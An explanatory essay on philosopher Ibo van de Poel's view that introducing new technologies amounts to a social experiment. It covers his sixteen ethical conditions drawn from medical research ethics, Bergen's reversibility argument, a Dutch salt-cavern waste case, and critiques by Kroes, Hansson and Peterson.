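# Ibo van de Poel's view of new technologies as social experiments

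## Why call the introduction of a new technology an experiment on society?

Ibo van de Poel is a philosopher of technology at Delft University of Technology. He argues that people who bring a little-tried technology into society are running an experiment on society, whether or not they think of it that way. He thinks such experiments should meet ethical conditions adapted from those for research on human beings. *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2015), his main statement of the view, lists sixteen conditions. According to the World Economic Forum's short profile, *Ibo Van de Poel*, he took a doctorate in science and technology studies in 1998 and has worked in Delft's section for ethics and philosophy of technology since 1997.

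### What makes a technology experimental

Van de Poel calls a technology experimental if people have so little operational experience with it that they cannot readily judge its social benefits and risks from experience. He calls the introduction of such a technology into society a social experiment. Introducing Google Glass, spectacles with a built-in camera and display, was surely a social experiment, while building a new bridge to a known design is not. Nuclear power falls in between. Operators had run reactors for more than fifty years when he wrote, so in some respects the technology was no longer experimental. But nuclear waste needs safe storage for up to 10,000 years, and fifty years of experience is very little by comparison.

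A technology can be experimental with respect to one effect and not another, and its age alone does not determine whether it is experimental. Van de Poel sets no sharp threshold for how much experience is enough to make a technology no longer experimental, writing that this may depend on the technology and on which effects one is worried about. A university teaching text, *Experimental Technology & The Principles of Engineering Ethics*, goes further and treats being experimental as a matter of degree, so that even a new bridge may be a little experimental. A technology can also become experimental again. Van de Poel, Mehos and Asveld (2017), in the *Introduction* to a volume they edited, give the Fukushima nuclear disaster as a case where an unexpected event left society to cope with new uncertainties about a technology already in use.

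In *Ethics, Technology, and Engineering* (2011), a textbook for engineering students, van de Poel and Lambèr Royakkers discuss why engineers don't finish testing a technology before introducing it. They compare a newly designed product to a scientific hypothesis that the product will work properly. Engineers test it in simulations, laboratories and small field trials. Van de Poel and Royakkers speak of a "societal experiment" when the final test of the product's hazards and functioning takes place through actual use.

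The textbook gives four reasons why testing before release falls short, drawing on *Society as a laboratory* (1994), by the sociologists Wolfgang Krohn and Johannes Weyer. Testers may overlook a hazard altogether, as the designers of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge did. Test conditions may differ from conditions of use in a way that nobody recognises as relevant until the product is out; the textbook's example is the herbicide 2,4,5-T. Some harms, such as those of DDT and dioxin, build up slowly or arise when substances interact, which can hardly be reproduced in a laboratory. Finally, some systems feed back on themselves in ways that make their future impossible to predict, even when they are fully deterministic. These include natural systems and socio-technical ones, which depend on people and institutions as well as hardware and software.

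More imaginative testing could reduce the problems of overlooked hazards and unrepresentative trials. It can do much less about effects that accumulate slowly or arise from feedback, so the claim that society itself is the laboratory seems hardest to reject for those effects.

### The control dilemma and the limits of prediction

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the control dilemma in 1980. Early on, people can easily change a technology but do not know what its social effects will be. By the time they know, the technology is so entrenched that it is hard to change.

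Krohn and Weyer's account of DDT fits this pattern. In 1948, when the insecticide had barely come into use, the American Medical Association warned that its chronic effects were "entirely unexplored". Nobody deciding whether to spray that year knew that DDT collected in the fat tissue of women and female animals and passed to their newborn young, that it accumulated in soil and groundwater, or that insects would develop resistance. Researchers discovered these effects only gradually.

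Most attempts to escape the dilemma try to reduce the early ignorance by predicting a technology's effects better. Van de Poel's examples include constructive technology assessment, value sensitive design and the ethics research attached to the Human Genome Project. He calls the goal laudable but objects that anticipation will usually leave some unknowns, and that surprises remain likely however hard people try.

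Van de Poel argues that regulators risk missing the consequences that actually occur, whether they rely on what science can already prove or, in the name of precaution, on possible scenarios whose probability nobody knows. He borrows the phrase "technologies of hubris" from Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and society, who applies it to methods such as risk assessment and cost-benefit analysis when people rely on them for control under high uncertainty. She argues that relying on them this way means denying ignorance, cutting short the moral discussion and leaving no room to learn from errors and catastrophes.

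In 2006 the Health Council of the Netherlands advised that scientists should properly investigate the toxicity of non-biodegradable nanoparticles before companies put them on the market on a large scale. Van de Poel and Royakkers call this kind of strategy sensible, but they doubt that testing and introduction can be kept strictly apart, because in many cases people can properly assess the hazards only after introduction.

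Van de Poel's second objection to prediction is that some of the scenarios it produces are not only improbable but also morally thrilling, and they draw ethicists and regulators away from more important questions. For example, in 1986 the engineer Eric Drexler described a scenario, since known as "grey goo", in which tiny robots get out of control, copy themselves and consume all the matter on the planet. Drexler later conceded that this was not very likely and that other concerns about nanotechnology deserved more attention.

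This seems the weaker of his two objections. If forecasters pick bad scenarios, one remedy is to pick better ones, and a reader who thinks that small chances of enormous catastrophe deserve a good deal of attention will not accept that unlikely scenarios are a distraction. The objection from surprise avoids both replies, because technologies will have some effects that nobody foresaw, however well forecasters choose their scenarios.

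### Small steps and what people learn from them

Van de Poel proposes incrementalism instead of relying on prediction. Developers or authorities first introduce the technology on a limited scale and monitor its social effects as they emerge. They use what they find to improve both the technology and how they introduce it, and they widen its use as they learn. If this works, it eases the control dilemma, because people learn about the effects while the technology is still easy to change.

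Every element of van de Poel's view comes from earlier work, which he credits. The philosopher Karl Popper argued for "piecemeal social engineering", in which reformers experiment in a limited part of society and learn from their errors, rather than revolutionary change. The political scientist Charles Lindblom explained that planners can seldom do better than this, because they can process only so much information and face too many unknowns to plan comprehensively. They have to "muddle through". Collingridge applied this idea to technology in a 1992 book, where he traced a number of costly technical failures to a lack of flexibility and of trial and error. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky warned that attempts to anticipate and prevent particular risks often reduce people's resilience, by which he meant their ability to cope with risks they did not expect.

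Van de Poel takes from the four of them a reason for caution that does not depend on predicting harm. Even a developer who has no idea what might go wrong has grounds to start small, stay flexible and keep something in reserve.

The method is limited because people can learn about effects only once they appear. A small trial of a substance that causes harm over thirty years will look fine after two, and nobody will monitor a waste store for 10,000 years before deciding whether to build the next one.

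Introducing a technology in small steps also does not settle the direction of its development. Asveld and Stemerding (2017), in *Social learning in the bioeconomy*, studied a dispute over biobased innovation at Ecover, a maker of cleaning products. They recommend gradual scaling up and adaptability as ways to learn deliberately and avoid large-scale damage. But a major point of dispute was the innovation's future trajectory, and people who object to that trajectory will not be much reassured by gradual scaling up.

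There is more to find out than whether a technology is safe. In his chapter *Society as a laboratory to experiment with new technologies* (2017), van de Poel separates three challenges, and a kind of learning goes with each:

- Learning about impacts: what benefits and harms the technology actually brings, and whether the benefits outweigh the risks.
- Institutional learning: which organisations, rules and forms of regulation the technology needs, since technology and society have to adapt to each other and the law tends to lag behind.
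- Normative learning: how to answer moral questions and dilemmas that the technology itself creates.

Google Glass can illustrate the difference. One question about impacts is how bystanders behave when a stranger's glasses may be filming them. An institutional question is whether cinemas and hospitals need rules about such glasses. A normative question is what privacy people can fairly expect from each other in a public street, and few had reason to ask it in that form before wearable cameras.

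In normative learning, people revise the standards by which they judge a technology while the experiment is running, whereas researchers in a drug trial fix the measure of success before they begin. An assessment written at the start of a social experiment can therefore go out of date even if all its factual predictions come true.

### From a single decision to a continuing experiment

If people keep learning about a technology for years after it arrives, they shouldn't try to settle whether to accept it with a single verdict at the start. 4TU.Ethics' *New Technologies as Social Experiments*, the description of a research project that van de Poel led, says that proponents and opponents in public controversies disagree radically about the grounds for the decision, but both assume that there is only one decision to make. Van de Poel instead asks under what conditions people may go on experimenting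 with a technology, rather than whether it is acceptable. They can ask this again later, with more evidence, and get a different answer.

The philosopher Martin Peterson covers the proposal in a textbook. *Technology Assessments and Social Experiments*, Oxford University Press's summary of the chapter, says the new question "might be easier to answer" than the old one. It also notes that nobody has formally tested the idea in an institutionalised form. Regulators have therefore not yet demonstrated the advantages that philosophers claim for it.

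Continuing an experiment only "under conditions" also assumes that someone can stop it, which is often doubtful. Van de Poel and Royakkers warn that experiments in society are usually hard to stop, can do irreversible harm, and affect third parties. They note that an elementary particle behaving unexpectedly in an accelerator gives physicists an interesting fact, whereas a nanoparticle that turns out to be toxic after its release into society is also a potential disaster.

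Van de Poel argues that even after every reasonable effort to foresee a new technology's consequences, unanticipated ones remain likely, so any introduction of a new technology is a *de facto* social experiment. People can choose whether to run that experiment deliberately and responsibly. To be run that way, he writes, it must satisfy epistemological constraints, so that people learn something from it, and ethical constraints, because it may seriously harm individuals and society as a whole.

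Dioxin is an example of an experiment on society that nobody ran deliberately. Krohn and Weyer recount how workers making herbicides and wood preservatives developed a severe skin disorder in 1949, at Monsanto in West Virginia after an accident and at Boehringer in Hamburg during normal production. A Hamburg scientist identified the poison as dioxin, an unwanted by-product. Boehringer changed its process and in 1957 wrote to the other manufacturers worldwide about the danger and the remedy. At Dow, the American chemical company, someone filed the letter and forgot it. Manufacturers increased production by the old method. American forces used the herbicide mixture Agent Orange in Vietnam from 1961 to 1970, and the first reports of sick customers came in 1962.

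People did learn from all this exposure, but they learned slowly, and the harm was terrible. What one firm knew in 1957 changed little at the others, because nobody was responsible for acting on it across the industry. Van de Poel's deliberate experiment is meant to fill that gap by requiring monitoring and giving people clear responsibility for adapting or stopping the experiment when the monitoring reveals a problem.

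### Where the idea comes from

The idea that societies experiment on themselves predates its application to technology. Van de Poel traces it to the Chicago School of sociology and to the American philosopher John Dewey, who called policy measures a kind of experiment and treated moral principles as hypotheses to try out in new situations. Albion Small, one of the Chicago sociologists, observed in 1921 that laboratory scientists arrange their own experiments, while social scientists mostly have their "experiments arranged for" them.

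Mike Martin and Roland Schinzinger brought the idea into engineering ethics with their textbook *Ethics in Engineering* (1983). They described engineering as social experimentation and proposed informed consent as the test of whether it is acceptable. Van de Poel rejects this test as too narrow.

Krohn and Weyer came to the idea from the sociology of science, first in German with *Gesellschaft als Labor* in 1989 and then in an English article in 1994. They argue that society exempts scientists from moral blame for their errors on the condition that those errors have practically no effect outside the laboratory. "Real-life experiments" don't meet this condition, because society suffers the consequences when the theory is wrong.

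Safety theories are hard to test because the events that would test them are the accidents they are meant to prevent. In 1975, for example, someone at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in the United States used a candle to look for leaks and started a serious fire. The big reactor safety study of the year before had not considered that burning cable insulation could start a major accident. When investigators ran new tests that treated candles as a possible hazard, they found deficiencies in almost all American reactors.

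Krohn and Weyer had stricter criteria than van de Poel for what counts as an experiment. They required hypotheses, a set-up that can test them, and an organised research process, though they allowed that different actors might supply different parts. Van de Poel requires only a lack of operational experience with the technology when it is introduced. Critics have questioned this looser criterion.

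In 2007 the European Expert Group on Science and Governance included the idea in its advice to the European Commission. It wrote that "we are in an unavoidably experimental state" and objected that citizens were being enrolled in experiments "which are not called by name". Van de Poel quotes the passage both in his own writing and in his textbook with Royakkers.

The textbook section on engineering as a societal experiment draws on a chapter about nanotechnology that van de Poel published in 2009. Van de Poel and Royakkers end the section with five tentative principles, which cover informing people, democratic approval, giving those affected a say, protecting the vulnerable, and distributing risks and benefits fairly. All five reappear, reworded, among the sixteen conditions that van de Poel later published as sole author.

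Van de Poel published an intermediate version of his framework in a short article, *Nuclear Energy as a Social Experiment*, in October 2011, seven months after the Fukushima accident. He describes this version as very similar to the one from 2015. The later article adds a detailed derivation of the conditions from the principles of medical ethics.

By then the Dutch research council NWO had given him 1.5 million euros for a project on the question, which ran from June 2011 to June 2016. 4TU.Ethics lists its three test domains as nanotechnology, biotechnology and nuclear technology, chosen because each combines large potential benefits with potentially catastrophic hazards and much ignorance. The researchers planned to propose conditions for responsible experimentation, apply them in the three domains and revise them based on the results. TU Delft's *New Technologies as Social Experiments*,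 another page on the project, names seven researchers and gives adaptation to policy and industry as the next step.

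## When is such an experiment acceptable?

Researchers who test a drug on people normally need each participant's informed consent, which is agreement given with knowledge of what the trial involves. Martin and Schinzinger wanted engineers to meet the same standard. Engineers often cannot readily identify the individuals affected, so for those cases Martin and Schinzinger proposed a substitute. Someone must widely share the information a rational person would need, in a form people can understand. Then a group that collectively represents many people with similar interests, concerns and exposure to risk must consent on their behalf.

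### Why van de Poel gives up informed consent

Van de Poel doubts that anyone could find all the people a new technology might affect, even if developers introduce it in only part of society. If someone did find them all, requiring everyone's consent would give each person a veto, however large the benefits to others, a point he takes from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. The veto arises because technological risks are often collective. A patient who refuses to join a drug trial decides only for herself, but someone who lives beside a chemical plant cannot refuse the risk of an explosion without refusing it for the neighbours too.

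Some technologies are more like drugs because their risks are largely individual. Van de Poel's examples are nanoparticles in sunscreen and radiation from mobile phones, and a shopper can choose not to buy the sunscreen. But a third objection applies even here. The information a rational person would need may not exist, because nobody yet knows what the risks are. In medicine, he argues, researchers usually know at least which effects are possible, even if they cannot put reliable probabilities on them. One could reply that people sometimes accept a risk knowing that nobody can describe it. This is a form of consent, but it falls far short of what Martin and Schinzinger asked for.

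Their representative group doesn't fix the proposal either. They don't make clear whether the group has to be unanimous. If it does, a single member can still veto the experiment. If a majority is enough, van de Poel doubts that this would still be informed consent. He thinks majority approval may be justifiable in its own right, though, and later includes it among his conditions.

Van de Poel adds that, according to the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and his colleagues, informed consent is neither necessary nor sufficient for even clinical research to be ethical. He therefore turns to the principle behind informed consent, respect for autonomy, and to the other principles of medical ethics.

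### From medical codes to sixteen conditions

The bioethicists Tom Beauchamp and James Childress set out four such principles. Non-maleficence is the duty not to inflict harm, and beneficence is the duty to do good. Respect for autonomy means protecting people's own choices. Justice covers fair distribution, fair procedures and the protection of vulnerable groups.

Van de Poel checked whether these four principles cover what the rules for research on people require. He used three codes: the Nuremberg Code, written in response to the Nazi experiments on human beings; the 2013 version of the Helsinki Declaration, the World Medical Association's code for doctors; and the criteria for approving a study in the 2009 version of the Common Rule, the US federal regulation on research with human subjects. He labeled each article with as many of the four principles as he needed to account for its obligations.

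Nearly everything fitted, except for some articles that only explained the code and two that fitted only in part because they assigned a duty to a particular group. The Helsinki Declaration, for instance, keeps physicians responsible for their patients' health even after the patients have consented. Van de Poel labelled these cases "responsibility" and argued that they specify who has to act but don't add to what has to be done.

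Van de Poel found no obligations of justice in the Nuremberg Code. He suggests that its drafters had Nazi atrocities in mind and so concentrated on consent and preventing harm, and that nobody has revised the code since. The other two codes, which have been revised regularly, do contain such obligations. He infers that even the basic principles of research ethics may change over time.

The near-complete fit is less impressive than it seems, because Van de Poel defined his four labels so broadly that it is hard to think of a rule about research on people that fits none of them. The exercise also could only show that the principles cover medical research. As he points out, some technologies shift power from one group to another, which a drug trial rarely does.

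Van de Poel asked whether the concern behind each rule for medical experiments still applies to technology. He kept the duty to monitor and the right to withdraw almost unchanged, but rewrote other rules. Medical codes require qualified experimenters and sound scientific method, but a new technology often has no single experimenter, only engineers, companies and governments who each do part of the work. The medical rule is meant to ensure that society learns something. Van de Poel thinks that so many parties will learn only if they have divided the responsibilities clearly, and this became condition 9. Conditions 5 to 7 draw on the case for incrementalism made by Popper, Collingridge and Wildavsky.

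| Principle | Condition |
|---|---|
| Non-maleficence | 1. Exhaust other reasonable ways of learning about risks and benefits first |
| | 2. Monitor data and risks, with due care for privacy |
| | 3. Be able and willing to adapt or stop the experiment |
| | 4. Contain risks as far as reasonably possible |
| | 5. Scale up deliberately, to avoid large-scale harm and learn more |
| | 6. Keep the set-up flexible and avoid lock-in |
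| | 7. Do not undermine resilience |
| Beneficence | 8. Have reasonable grounds to expect social benefits |
| Beneficence and responsibility | 9. Settle who sets up, runs, monitors, evaluates, adapts and stops the experiment |
| Respect for autonomy | 10. Inform the experimental subjects |
| | 11. Get approval from democratically legitimised bodies |
| | 12. Give subjects influence over the experiment at every stage, including whether to stop it |
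| | 13. Let subjects withdraw |
| Justice | 14. Leave vulnerable people out, give them extra protection, or make sure they particularly profit |
| | 15. Distribute possible hazards and benefits fairly |
| Justice and non-maleficence | 16. Make harm reversible or, where that is impossible, compensate for it |

Van de Poel dropped a few medical rules, among them the Helsinki Declaration's duty to publish the results of a study. Dropping this duty looks like a mistake, because if Boehringer had published its warning about dioxin, doctors, workers and regulators could have read it too. Condition 10 requires only that the experiment's subjects be informed, and the people who need to know about a result are often not subjects.

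### How the main conditions work

Van de Poel's non-maleficence principle asks people to prevent harm as far as they reasonably can and, if it occurs anyway, to stop the experiment or reduce the harm. It cannot require that no harm occur, since the possibility of unknown harm is what makes the technology experimental. Someone has to monitor the experiment (condition 2), and someone has to be both able and willing to act on the findings (condition 3). Ability alone is not enough, since a company that could easily withdraw its product may have strong financial motives not to. Deliberate scaling up (condition 5) limits how many people an unexpected harm can affect before anyone notices it.

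Condition 6 keeps it possible to stop the experiment later by avoiding lock-in, which occurs when switching away from a technology has become very hard or costly. Asveld (2016), in *The Need for Governance by Experimentation*, finds lock-in in the European Union's biofuels policy. Biofuels were first seen as a green technology, but evidence to the contrary quickly emerged. By the time the European Commission proposed changing the policy, many member states had an economic interest in first-generation biofuels and resisted fiercely, which is an example of the control dilemma. Asveld argues that an experimental approach might have prevented the lock-in.

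The medical codes require a favourable ratio of benefits to risks. Van de Poel deliberately requires less, because weighing benefits against risks takes fairly accurate knowledge of how large they are, and that knowledge is usually missing for an experimental technology. Condition 8 requires only that it be reasonable to expect social benefits. He also defends this condition against people who think companies should be free to introduce whatever they like as long as they harm nobody. He replies that unknown harm is always possible, so it seems permissible to expose people to it only if they can expect at least some benefit in return.

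Condition 8 sets a low bar. Almost any developer can point to some plausible benefit, and the condition does not require the benefit to be large, or larger than another technology would bring. An experiment with a trivial benefit and a small chance of disaster would meet it. Such an experiment would have to be ruled out by other conditions, mainly those on containing risks and distributing them fairly.

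Conditions 10 to 13 together replace individual consent. Developers still have to inform people, but a democratically legitimised body approves the experiment on behalf of everyone affected, which van de Poel calls a form of collective consent. He recognises that a majority may demand unacceptable sacrifices from a few for the common good. To guard against this, the remaining conditions on autonomy give individuals a say in how the experiment runs and allow them to leave it, while the conditions on justice require special treatment for vulnerable people and say that no group should carry all the burdens without any of the benefits.

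The right to withdraw is hard to reconcile with van de Poel's argument against vetoes. A person can stop using a sunscreen, but withdrawing from the risk of a reactor accident means moving house or getting the reactor closed. A right to get it closed would be the veto that he rejected. For collective risks, the condition seems to make sense only if it means something weaker, such as help with moving away.

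Van de Poel describes all sixteen conditions as prima facie obligations, duties that hold unless a weightier moral reason overrides them. He expects people to revise the conditions if they often lead to morally bad results, and to specify them further for particular technologies as the effects become clearer. He also warns against using the list as a checklist. He writes that a framework that claimed to answer every question about acceptability without further debate would be another of Jasanoff's technologies of hubris. This is sensible, but because he doesn't rank the conditions, two people can accept all sixteen and still disagree about whether a particular experiment should go ahead.

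### Bergen's stronger demand for reversibility

Jan Peter Bergen, who wrote his doctorate under van de Poel, asks for more than condition 16. In *Reversible Experiments*, Bergen (2015) argues that an experimenter needs a reversible technology in case she learns that her experiment has become irresponsible or undesirable. He considers a technology reversible only if people can both stop its further development and deployment and undo its undesirable consequences.

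He ranks four ways of undoing consequences:

1. Remediation: remove the source of the problem and let the affected system largely restore itself.
2. Reconstruction: remove the source and actively rebuild the earlier state.
3. Containment: leave the source in place and shield people from it.
4. Compensation: pay the victims when even containment is impossible.

Each is for what the ones above it cannot solve, and designers have to provide for them in advance.

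Bergen tests the idea on the burial of highly radioactive waste deep underground in the United States, which fails both requirements. Federal agencies had been committed to burial since the 1950s and had invested little in alternatives, so by the 1980s they had nothing else ready. They were locked in even though the country had no working civil burial site. Burial is also a form of containment. Engineers are developing a process that could in theory cut the waste's dangerous lifetime to between 500 and 1,000 years, but they could hardly use it on waste already set in glass and sealed underground.

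Van de Poel makes many of the same points as Bergen, but under separate conditions. Conditions 3 and 6 cover stopping. Under condition 16, people should avoid irreversible harm if they can, and offer compensation if it happens anyway. Bergen requires that the technology itself can be both stopped and undone. He hardly counts compensation as reversal, and warns against claims that a technology is more reversible because its victims will be paid.

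Taken strictly, his demand would rule out nearly everything, and he later qualified it. In *Reflections on the Reversibility of Nuclear Energy Technologies*, Bergen (2017) concludes that full reversibility is neither feasible nor desirable, because of three dilemmas. Making consequences easier to undo can make a technology harder to stop, as when a waste treatment plant needs so much infrastructure that nobody can afford to abandon it. A technology also needs some stability to work. And people use technology to help others, so keeping it open to change may leave those others worse off. He settles on "as reversible as reasonably achievable", modelled on a rule from radiation protection, and leaves how to determine what is reasonable to later work. He also suggests a more concrete condition, which would have flagged the American case early, that at least one alternative must be available that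 could replace the experimental technology.

### A worked case: waste in Dutch salt caverns

In October 2015 van de Poel brought his approach to a dispute in Twente, in the east of the Netherlands, where decades of salt extraction had left underground caverns. A conference and an evening debate on 27 October were to deal with the costs and benefits of storing toxic incinerator ash in the caverns, according to the University of Twente's announcement of the event, *Mind the gap* (2015).

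The caverns were themselves a danger. In the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Van Veldhoven (D66)* (2015), written questions from the Dutch lower house with the government's answers, the economics minister explained that a cavern's roof can collapse layer by layer, moving the hole up from a depth of about 450 metres over 15 to 20 years. A sinkhole about 30 metres across can then open within hours. He counted 63 caverns that might cause subsidence. Six had become unstable in recent decades, and operators had filled two of those in time with lime slurry, a by-product of salt production. There was too little slurry for all of them, so the salt producer AkzoNobel and the waste company Twence proposed a pilot to fill three caverns with material based on residues such as incinerator ash.

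In *Salt caverns and toxic waste in Twente*, Nesvarova reports that van de Poel said at the debate that zero risk was impossible and asked his usual question about the conditions for continuing. AkzoNobel's project manager replied that the company constantly looked for uncertainties and that he told his researchers to look for a definite reason not to go ahead.

The plan meets some of the sixteen conditions well and others poorly. Filling three of the 63 caverns is a clear case of deliberate scaling up, and preventing sinkholes is a clear social benefit. German operators had also gained relevant experience by filling salt mines and caverns with residues since the mid-1990s. But twenty years is a short time for judging a store of heavy metals, which never decay.

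An interested party did most of the monitoring. AkzoNobel, one of the two companies proposing the ash, ran the programme meant to detect a moving cavern in time. Much would therefore depend on how closely the state mines regulator checked the company's figures, and on whether anyone looked for leaks as carefully as for subsidence.

Reversibility here depends on whether the companies could stop, remove the ash and repair any harm. They could stop at least between one cavern and the next, unless Twence came to depend on the caverns as an outlet for its ash. They could hardly take the ash out again. Roland Weber, a chemist who spoke at the debate, put the volume at about 525,000 cubic metres per cavern, and removing it would bring back the danger of collapse. If toxic substances reached the groundwater, the companies could perhaps repair part of the harm and compensate for the rest. Doing nothing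 is not reversible either. According to the Tweede Kamer answers, the ground above a collapsed cavern keeps settling for 30 to 50 years, and nobody can use it intensively during that time.

Elected bodies did have a say. The municipality of Enschede was considering changing its zoning plan, and the minister had to decide on a storage permit. Local politicians at the debate said the plan represented only the companies' view and that they wanted to consider every other possibility first. Residents seem to have been more hostile. The Tweede Kamer's later *Vragen van het lid Smaling (SP)* (2016) cites a press report whose headline was that the population did not want the filling. So a national body might have approved the plan against the wishes of the people living above the caverns, and condition 11 does not specify whose approval counts.

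AkzoNobel would have gained a solution for its old caverns, and Twence a destination for its ash. The residents would have gained firmer ground but borne the risk of a leak. This distribution is doubtful because lime slurry would give them the same firm ground without the ash. The conditions therefore seem to favour slurry and to allow ash, at most, for caverns that slurry would reach too late.

Dutch policy has since moved in that direction. *Afval in zoutcavernes*, a 2025 report for the Dutch climate ministry by Kampman, van Dam and colleagues, quotes the national waste plan of 2021. Until then, according to the plan, operators had stabilised caverns only with waste from salt production, and public support for using waste deep underground was limited. The plan still allowed for a pilot, but its successor does not. An operator who wants to stabilise a cavern with other waste must now show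 that filling is necessary and that there is too little slurry, then compare the waste with a primary raw material on environmental impact, long-term and operational risks, and cost. This comparison requires weighing predicted effects, which van de Poel tried to avoid in condition 8.

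## Is it really an experiment, and does calling it one help?

One can judge the salt cavern plan against all sixteen conditions without deciding whether filling the caverns would be an experiment. Peter Kroes, a philosopher of technology, doubts that introducing a technology into society is an experiment in the scientific sense. Martin Peterson doubts that treating it as one helps anyone decide whether the technology is acceptable.

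### Who stands outside the system?

Kroes begins with control, which he finds central to experiments in both the natural and the social sciences. An experimenter chooses what kind of system to study and then leaves it as it is, because changing it would start a different experiment. She also controls the conditions. She may shut out disturbances, set one variable and measure another, or randomly assign people to a treated group and a comparison group. She doesn't control the outcome, because she would learn nothing from an experiment whose outcome she could fix. She acts on the system from outside it throughout the experiment.

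Real experiments often fall short of this ideal. Agricultural researchers run field trials to see how crops behave in conditions they do not control. Kroes does not treat these trials as counterexamples to his account, because the researchers can still intervene from outside. Schickore (2024) writes in *Controlled Experiments* that an uncontrolled intervention is arguably not a genuine experiment, but also that experiments on living things are notoriously difficult to control because organisms are so complex and variable. So incomplete control alone can't disqualify the introduction of a technology from being an experiment.

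Kroes argues that there is a more basic problem, which is that nobody is outside a socio-technical system such as an electricity supply. The system depends on laws, billing, insurance and operators as much as on cables. People disagree about what it is for, so they also disagree about where its boundaries lie. Managers can write protocols, but operators may go on strike, or break a protocol because they think following it would be wrong. Various parties try to redesign parts of the system from within. The whole system may also behave in ways that nobody can control by controlling its parts, and blackouts are an often cited example.

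Kroes is also wary of assuming that someone can stop the experiment and return to the start. An engineer who loads a beam until it buckles can stop the test, but she can't get the straight beam back. Researchers ended the Stanford prison experiment early for moral reasons, whereas the operators whose test led to the Chernobyl disaster could no longer control what they had started. Kroes concludes that introducing a socio-technical system is at best a different kind of experiment, and he urges caution in carrying over moral rules such as informed consent.

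Van de Poel concedes much of this. He accepts that there is no single experimenter, and he writes that people learn about an intervention already under way by trial and error rather than by testing hypotheses. He has also dropped the requirement of individual consent, though for other reasons, so Kroes's warning is a bigger problem for Martin and Schinzinger than for him.

However, van de Poel's condition 3 still requires some control, because someone must be able to stop the experiment. His best reply is probably that he is demanding control, whereas Kroes is describing how introductions usually go. A technology that nobody can stop once it is released fails condition 3, which is a reason not to release it. This reply works well enough where someone has partial control. A regulator can withdraw a licence and a company can recall a product, even if neither controls what users do. The reply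 works less well for technologies that spread through many firms and countries. The condition would either rule out almost all such technologies or, as a prima facie obligation, be outweighed so often that it meant little.

### What people can learn without control

Kroes also argues that incrementalism makes it unclear which experiment developers are running, what they have learned and what it applies to, because it requires them to change a technology while they are studying it. Suppose a city tries out delivery robots and people complain. In the same month, the company slows the robots down and the council bans them from narrow pavements. If accidents then fall, nobody can tell which change was responsible.

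The political scientist Christopher Ansell describes what he calls a "design experiment". The experimenters assume that the world is messy and don't try to isolate single variables. They refine the intervention by repeatedly redesigning it, and the practitioners often become experimenters themselves. Ansell grants that this gives up the powerful verification that controlled experiments provide, and that some people might deny it is experimental at all. Kroes suggests that design experiments may suit new technologies better, but the redesigning makes him doubt, too, whether they are really experiments.

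Ansell's description fits van de Poel's view closely and gives him a partial answer. The council can know that fewer people are getting hurt without knowing which change reduced the accidents, but it needs to know which one did if it wants to advise another city or lift one of the two restrictions.

In a later chapter for a volume that van de Poel co-edited, *New Perspectives on Technology in Society* (2017), Kroes allows for experiments of this kind. He distinguishes scientific experiments, which aim at knowledge of regularities, from practical experiments, which aim to bring about a desired state of affairs. People running a practical experiment may learn how to reach their goal, or that they should adjust the goal to the means they have. Kroes counts a purposeful intervention as an experiment only if the people intervening also intend to learn from it and inquire systematically.

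Van de Poel's definition contains no such requirement. By Kroes's test, the herbicide manufacturers who kept using the old process after Boehringer's warning were just exposing people to dioxin, not experimenting with it. Van de Poel could accept this with little change to his view by saying that people who introduce an experimental technology *ought* to treat it as an experiment, and that until they do, they impose the risks of an experiment without the learning.

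Poor learning is an ethical problem as well as a scientific one. Van de Poel cites Emanuel and his colleagues, who treat valid science as an ethical requirement for clinical research, and explains that valid experiments produce knowledge that benefits society. If social experiments produce only loose and local lessons, this benefit does less to justify exposing people to them.

Sven Ove Hansson, whose point about vetoes van de Poel borrows, has a stricter account of experiments but one that gives more practical help. Hansson (2015), in *Experiments*, defines an experiment as a procedure that intervenes in some object in order to obtain an outcome that is predictable at least in part. He requires repeatability, since without it the experimenter has no evidence of anything regular. He then distinguishes two types:

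- An epistemic experiment seeks information about how the world works. Nobody need want its outcome for its own sake.
- An action-guiding experiment looks for an outcome that people actually want, by means of an intervention that they might use outside the experiment. A trial of a painkiller is one.

Introducing a technology is much closer to the action-guiding type of experiment, which Hansson argues is older than science and depends little on theory. Builders of High Gothic cathedrals made the pillars of each new church somewhat slimmer than those of its predecessors, and used cracks in the mortar to see where they needed extra support. They experimented in small steps on buildings that people used and watched for trouble, which is roughly what van de Poel recommends.

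The simplest action-guiding experiment is to do X and see whether Y follows. Unless the experimenter already knows that Y would not have happened anyway, she must also refrain from X in similar circumstances and compare the results. Mende farmers in Sierra Leone make such a comparison when they plant two kinds of seed in adjacent rows. A company that releases a product everywhere at once has no similar place without the product to use as a comparison. This is a good reason, besides limiting harm, to introduce a technology in some places before others. Such comparisons are possible for social interventions too. Van de Poel mentions the American Income Maintenance Experiments of 1968 to 1982, part of a tradition in which researchers used randomised trials or comparison groups as far as they could.

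Kroes thinks Hansson ties experiments too closely to regularities and so leaves out learning by analogy from one case to another. Even so, Hansson's list of common errors applies to practical experiments. One of these errors is evaluator bias, where people see the results they expect. This is another reason to worry about AkzoNobel monitoring its own caverns.

### Peterson's objection

Peterson published his objection in *Ethics, Policy and Environment* in 2013, and van de Poel replied in the same issue with *Why New Technologies Should be Conceived as Social Experiments*. Van de Poel begins by restating the objection, which he says seems straightforward. It is that his proposal would replace the question of whether a technology is ethically acceptable with the question of whether it is "an ethically acceptable social experiment", as Oxford University Press words it in its summary of Peterson's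 textbook chapter.

This replacement may seem unhelpful because both questions contain the words "ethically acceptable". If people cannot tell whether a technology is acceptable, adding "social experiment" doesn't by itself give them a standard. And if the new question is easier, that may be because answering it settles less. People could judge a technology acceptable as an experiment and remain just as unsure whether they should live with it permanently.

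Peterson's wider theory may help explain his impatience with the framing. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he defends five principles as necessary and jointly sufficient for analysing every case in the ethics of technology: cost-benefit, precaution, sustainability, autonomy and fairness. He means them to determine what is right or wrong all things considered, whereas other reasons can outweigh van de Poel's conditions. If the five principles are enough, whether a technology is experimental is presumably just one more fact to consider when applying them. The two philosophers' values overlap a good deal, since autonomy is on both lists and fairness is close to van de Poel's justice, and they seem to disagree more about what to apply the values to.

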